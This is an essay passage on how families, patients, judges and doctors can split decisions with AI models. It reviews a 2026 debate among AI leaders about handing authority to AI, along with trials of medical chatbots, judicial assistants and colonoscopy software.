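In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how far to trust AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning ones that far surpass human intelligence. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

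According to Mills, supporters of handing tasks over to AI argue that once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They argue, for example, that people should drive much less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. This argument relies on a track record in the same task, and it is a good one for driving.

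Critics fear that each such step makes the next one easier, until people have given up control of their own future. Reflecting on a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that not all of them welcome it.

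Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports his argument that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old debates about autocracy, in which a ruler's quick decisions never justified giving up self-determination. He also accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks letting AI complete such tasks is often desirable and could save many lives, though he would slow or stop it in some cases, such as when AI builds its own successors without enough human supervision.

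In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei also criticizes his rivals, saying that they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks are compatible with his reply if "life-critical cases" meant tasks like driving, but he could have clarified that.

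The two sides are closer than their quotations make them seem, since Altman and Amodei both say that people should stay in control and both sell systems that do more and more work alone. The harder disagreement is about where a task ends and governing begins. Driving the father to the hospital is a task, but deciding whether he may go on living in his own house is a way of governing him, though on a far smaller scale than governing a country. A model with an excellent record would be worth listening to on that question, but if it also made the decision, he would lose something that good outcomes could not give back. Amodei makes the same objection to efficient autocrats.

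## Can people supply the particulars and leave the general knowledge to the machine?

A family can use what a model knows and still make the decision about their father themselves. One way is for the model to supply general knowledge about falls and pills while the family supplies the facts about him. Similarly, Aristotle's man who knew that light meats are wholesome only needed a cook to tell him which meats are light. This arrangement went badly when researchers tested it with illness in a large British trial.

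### The Oxford medical trial

For the trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

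The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in Britain to play the patients. They randomly assigned most of them one of three models to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the health service's website. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

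| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a model | just under half | no clear difference from people with a model |

Consulting a model made people worse at naming what might be wrong and no better at deciding what to do. The published odds of naming what might be wrong were 1.76 times as high for people without a model.

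Information went missing in both directions between the people and the models. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the person's opening message left out important facts. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

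People also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models' replies included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were right, only slightly more than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. In the most alarming example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The second answer was correct, because the scenario was a case of bleeding around the brain.

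Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such bleeding. This may explain the different advice, which Bean and colleagues present as inconsistency. The omission does not excuse the advice the first person got, because the other symptoms also fit meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

The gap between 95% and 34% probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. People named only 1.3 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may have named more, giving it more chances to be right. The gap of about 12 points in choosing a course of action does not have this weakness. The participants were also only acting as patients. A real patient knows where it hurts without having to recall it from a page, but may be too frightened or ill to explain it well. All three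 models date from 2024.

### Knowing what to mention

A person can report the relevant facts only if they know which facts are relevant, and that is part of the general knowledge they wanted from the model. To the student, "suddenly" may be just another detail in the story about the cinema. Hayek's shipper avoids this problem because he knows his trade well enough to see that an empty hold matters. A patient also sees the particulars firsthand, but lacks the expertise to tell which ones matter.

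Doctors learn the particulars of a patient's case by asking questions, and they use their general knowledge to decide what to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient agreed with the one finally accepted.

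A model could conduct the same kind of interview, but the models of July 2026 often did not. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on them. One case begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In later messages, the patient reports having skipped their insulin and breathing strangely, which suggests a dangerous complication of diabetes. In their first replies, all three models gave advice on home care, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines.

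Across the four cases, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the other case, which began "chest hurt", all three models began with warning signs and asked questions. The models were most careful when the patient's own words already sounded alarming, which is when the patient least needs help noticing the danger.

The researchers then told the models to ask the most important questions first. None of the 12 first replies gave early advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines straight away. The instruction improved the order of the conversation more than what the models noticed. This was a small demonstration, with cases chosen to show the problem and one run of each.

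A larger test supports the same conclusion. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models a short instruction to be brief, safe and practical. When the models should have asked for more information, only 33.5% of their replies did so. However, each reply got a single label, so some that mixed questions with a recommendation may have been counted as failures.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, defend the models against a study in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They object that the study made the model choose from four options and discouraged it from asking questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the tests by Hua's teams, where the models could ask questions but often gave advice instead.

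Models do better when developers make them interview the user. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of an AI agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked questions to draw out more information. Those four were on average 27.6% more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a health professional. Versions that asked the standard questions taught in medical schools scored 77.5%, and versions that made up their own scored 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

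That result is encouraging because it means a short list of questions can bring out many of the relevant details. Kant was right that no list covers every case, but a patient with an ordinary illness may not need one that does. The experiment used an old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only 1,228 of the users reported a diagnosis. It also measured only what the agent concluded, so it did not test whether users would pick out the right suggestion. Users may not mind the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred an AI that asked questions for four turns before it answered.

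Another approach is to use the model to gather information from patients and have a doctor make the decision. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients. Some talked to a chatbot, which wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. Their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 for patients who had not used it, and the specialists rated the coordination of their care much higher.

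But in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, the specialists in the comparison group received reports that gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have looked helpful. Patients also spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot to save the doctor 1.3 minutes. Still, the machine collects the particulars and an expert judges them, which is nearly the opposite of the proposed remedy.

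### Choosing among the suggestions

Choosing the right suggestion is a problem in business too. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 assistant to a randomly chosen group of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and compared them with the rest. The final version reports no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have done over 15% better.

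The two groups differed in which advice they followed, but they did not seem to ask different questions or get different advice. Suppose the assistant suggests lower prices, longer hours and a new sign, each of which would help some shops. An owner who knows that all her customers come before work will ignore the advice about longer hours, while another may follow it and pay someone to staff an empty shop all evening. A newer model would probably make better suggestions than GPT-4, but the owner would still have to tell it when her customers come.

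Older experiments with other kinds of AI show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse.

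Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who could barely spot a fake review also could not tell when to overrule the AI. This resembles Meehl's warning to experts who want to overrule a formula, and it would also explain the Kenyan results.

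These experiments are weaker evidence about dividing the work than the totals suggest, because in over 95% of the systems the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Judges who learned what to ask for

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training helps people use a model for the right parts of their work. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges got the assistant and six evening classes on how to use it. Another 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182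 got only the general course.

The judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those who had it without training. They also asked it fewer open-ended legal questions and more often had it improve or summarise a text. A judge can check a summary against the file, but to check a statement about the law she may have to do the research herself.

Courts with more of these judges resolved more cases. The estimated gain for a district with a typical share of them was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, but this is only weak evidence that the decisions were as good as before, since people who receive a bad judgment may lack the money to appeal. The estimate is based on whole districts because the official records do not list case counts by judge.

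The training taught judges to use the machine more for work whose results they could easily check, and less as an authority on general rules. This moved them away from the division of work that seems most natural, in which judges, who already have the particulars from the file and the courtroom, get the law from the machine.

### What happens to the eye without practice

Even a good division of the work could eventually weaken people's ability to notice particulars. If Aristotle is right that this ability comes from experience, people may lose it, or never acquire it, once they rely on a machine to notice particulars for them.

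The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but used it only on certain days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% on days without it in the three months after.

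The software may not have caused the drop. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The patients also differed, although the drop remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Either a loss of skill or a heavier workload could explain that.

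In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues wrote in a reply to letters about their study that they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

If the effect is real, three months seems too short for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have looked less carefully because they had got used to waiting for the software's marks. In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that shifting doctors' attention to other parts of the examination is not necessarily harmful. They recommend regular practice with the software off, and separate checks on how well doctors do with and without it.

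Beginners are a greater worry because they have no such skill yet. A young doctor who has only confirmed the software's marks might not learn to see what it misses. The Polish study cannot show whether this happens, since all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But if people are to supply the particulars, someone has to train each new generation to recognise them.

### When the division works

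Somebody has to notice what matters, but it doesn't have to be the person who starts the conversation. If the problem is common and has well-known danger signs, the model can do it, as long as it asks questions before giving advice. The daughter could also ask the model what information it would need about a man of her father's age who lives alone, and then go and look in his kitchen. But no standard list will include the neighbour who looked in on him every evening until she moved away last month. The family needs somebody who knows his daily life well to notice that, and this may not be the person typing.

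The person also has to be able to check the machine's answer. The daughter can ring a pharmacist to check a claim that two of her father's pills do not mix, but she cannot easily check a prediction that he will cope for another year. If she cannot tell a good prediction from a bad one and the model has the better record, her corrections may make the prediction worse, as people's corrections did with the hotel reviews. That is a reason to leave the prediction alone, but not to give up the decision, because the decision also depends on what her father wants.

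How much checking is worthwhile depends on whether the family can undo their next step. They can stop using a morning carer after a week if he hates it, but he cannot go back home once they sell his house to pay for a nursing home. A patient who goes to bed after skipping insulin may not get a chance to correct the mistake. When the facts are uncertain and nobody is in immediate danger, the family would do better to start with a step they can reverse, such as a month's trial stay in the nursing home before they sell anything. The month would also show them how he lives there, which they could not have found out beforehand, even with the model's help.
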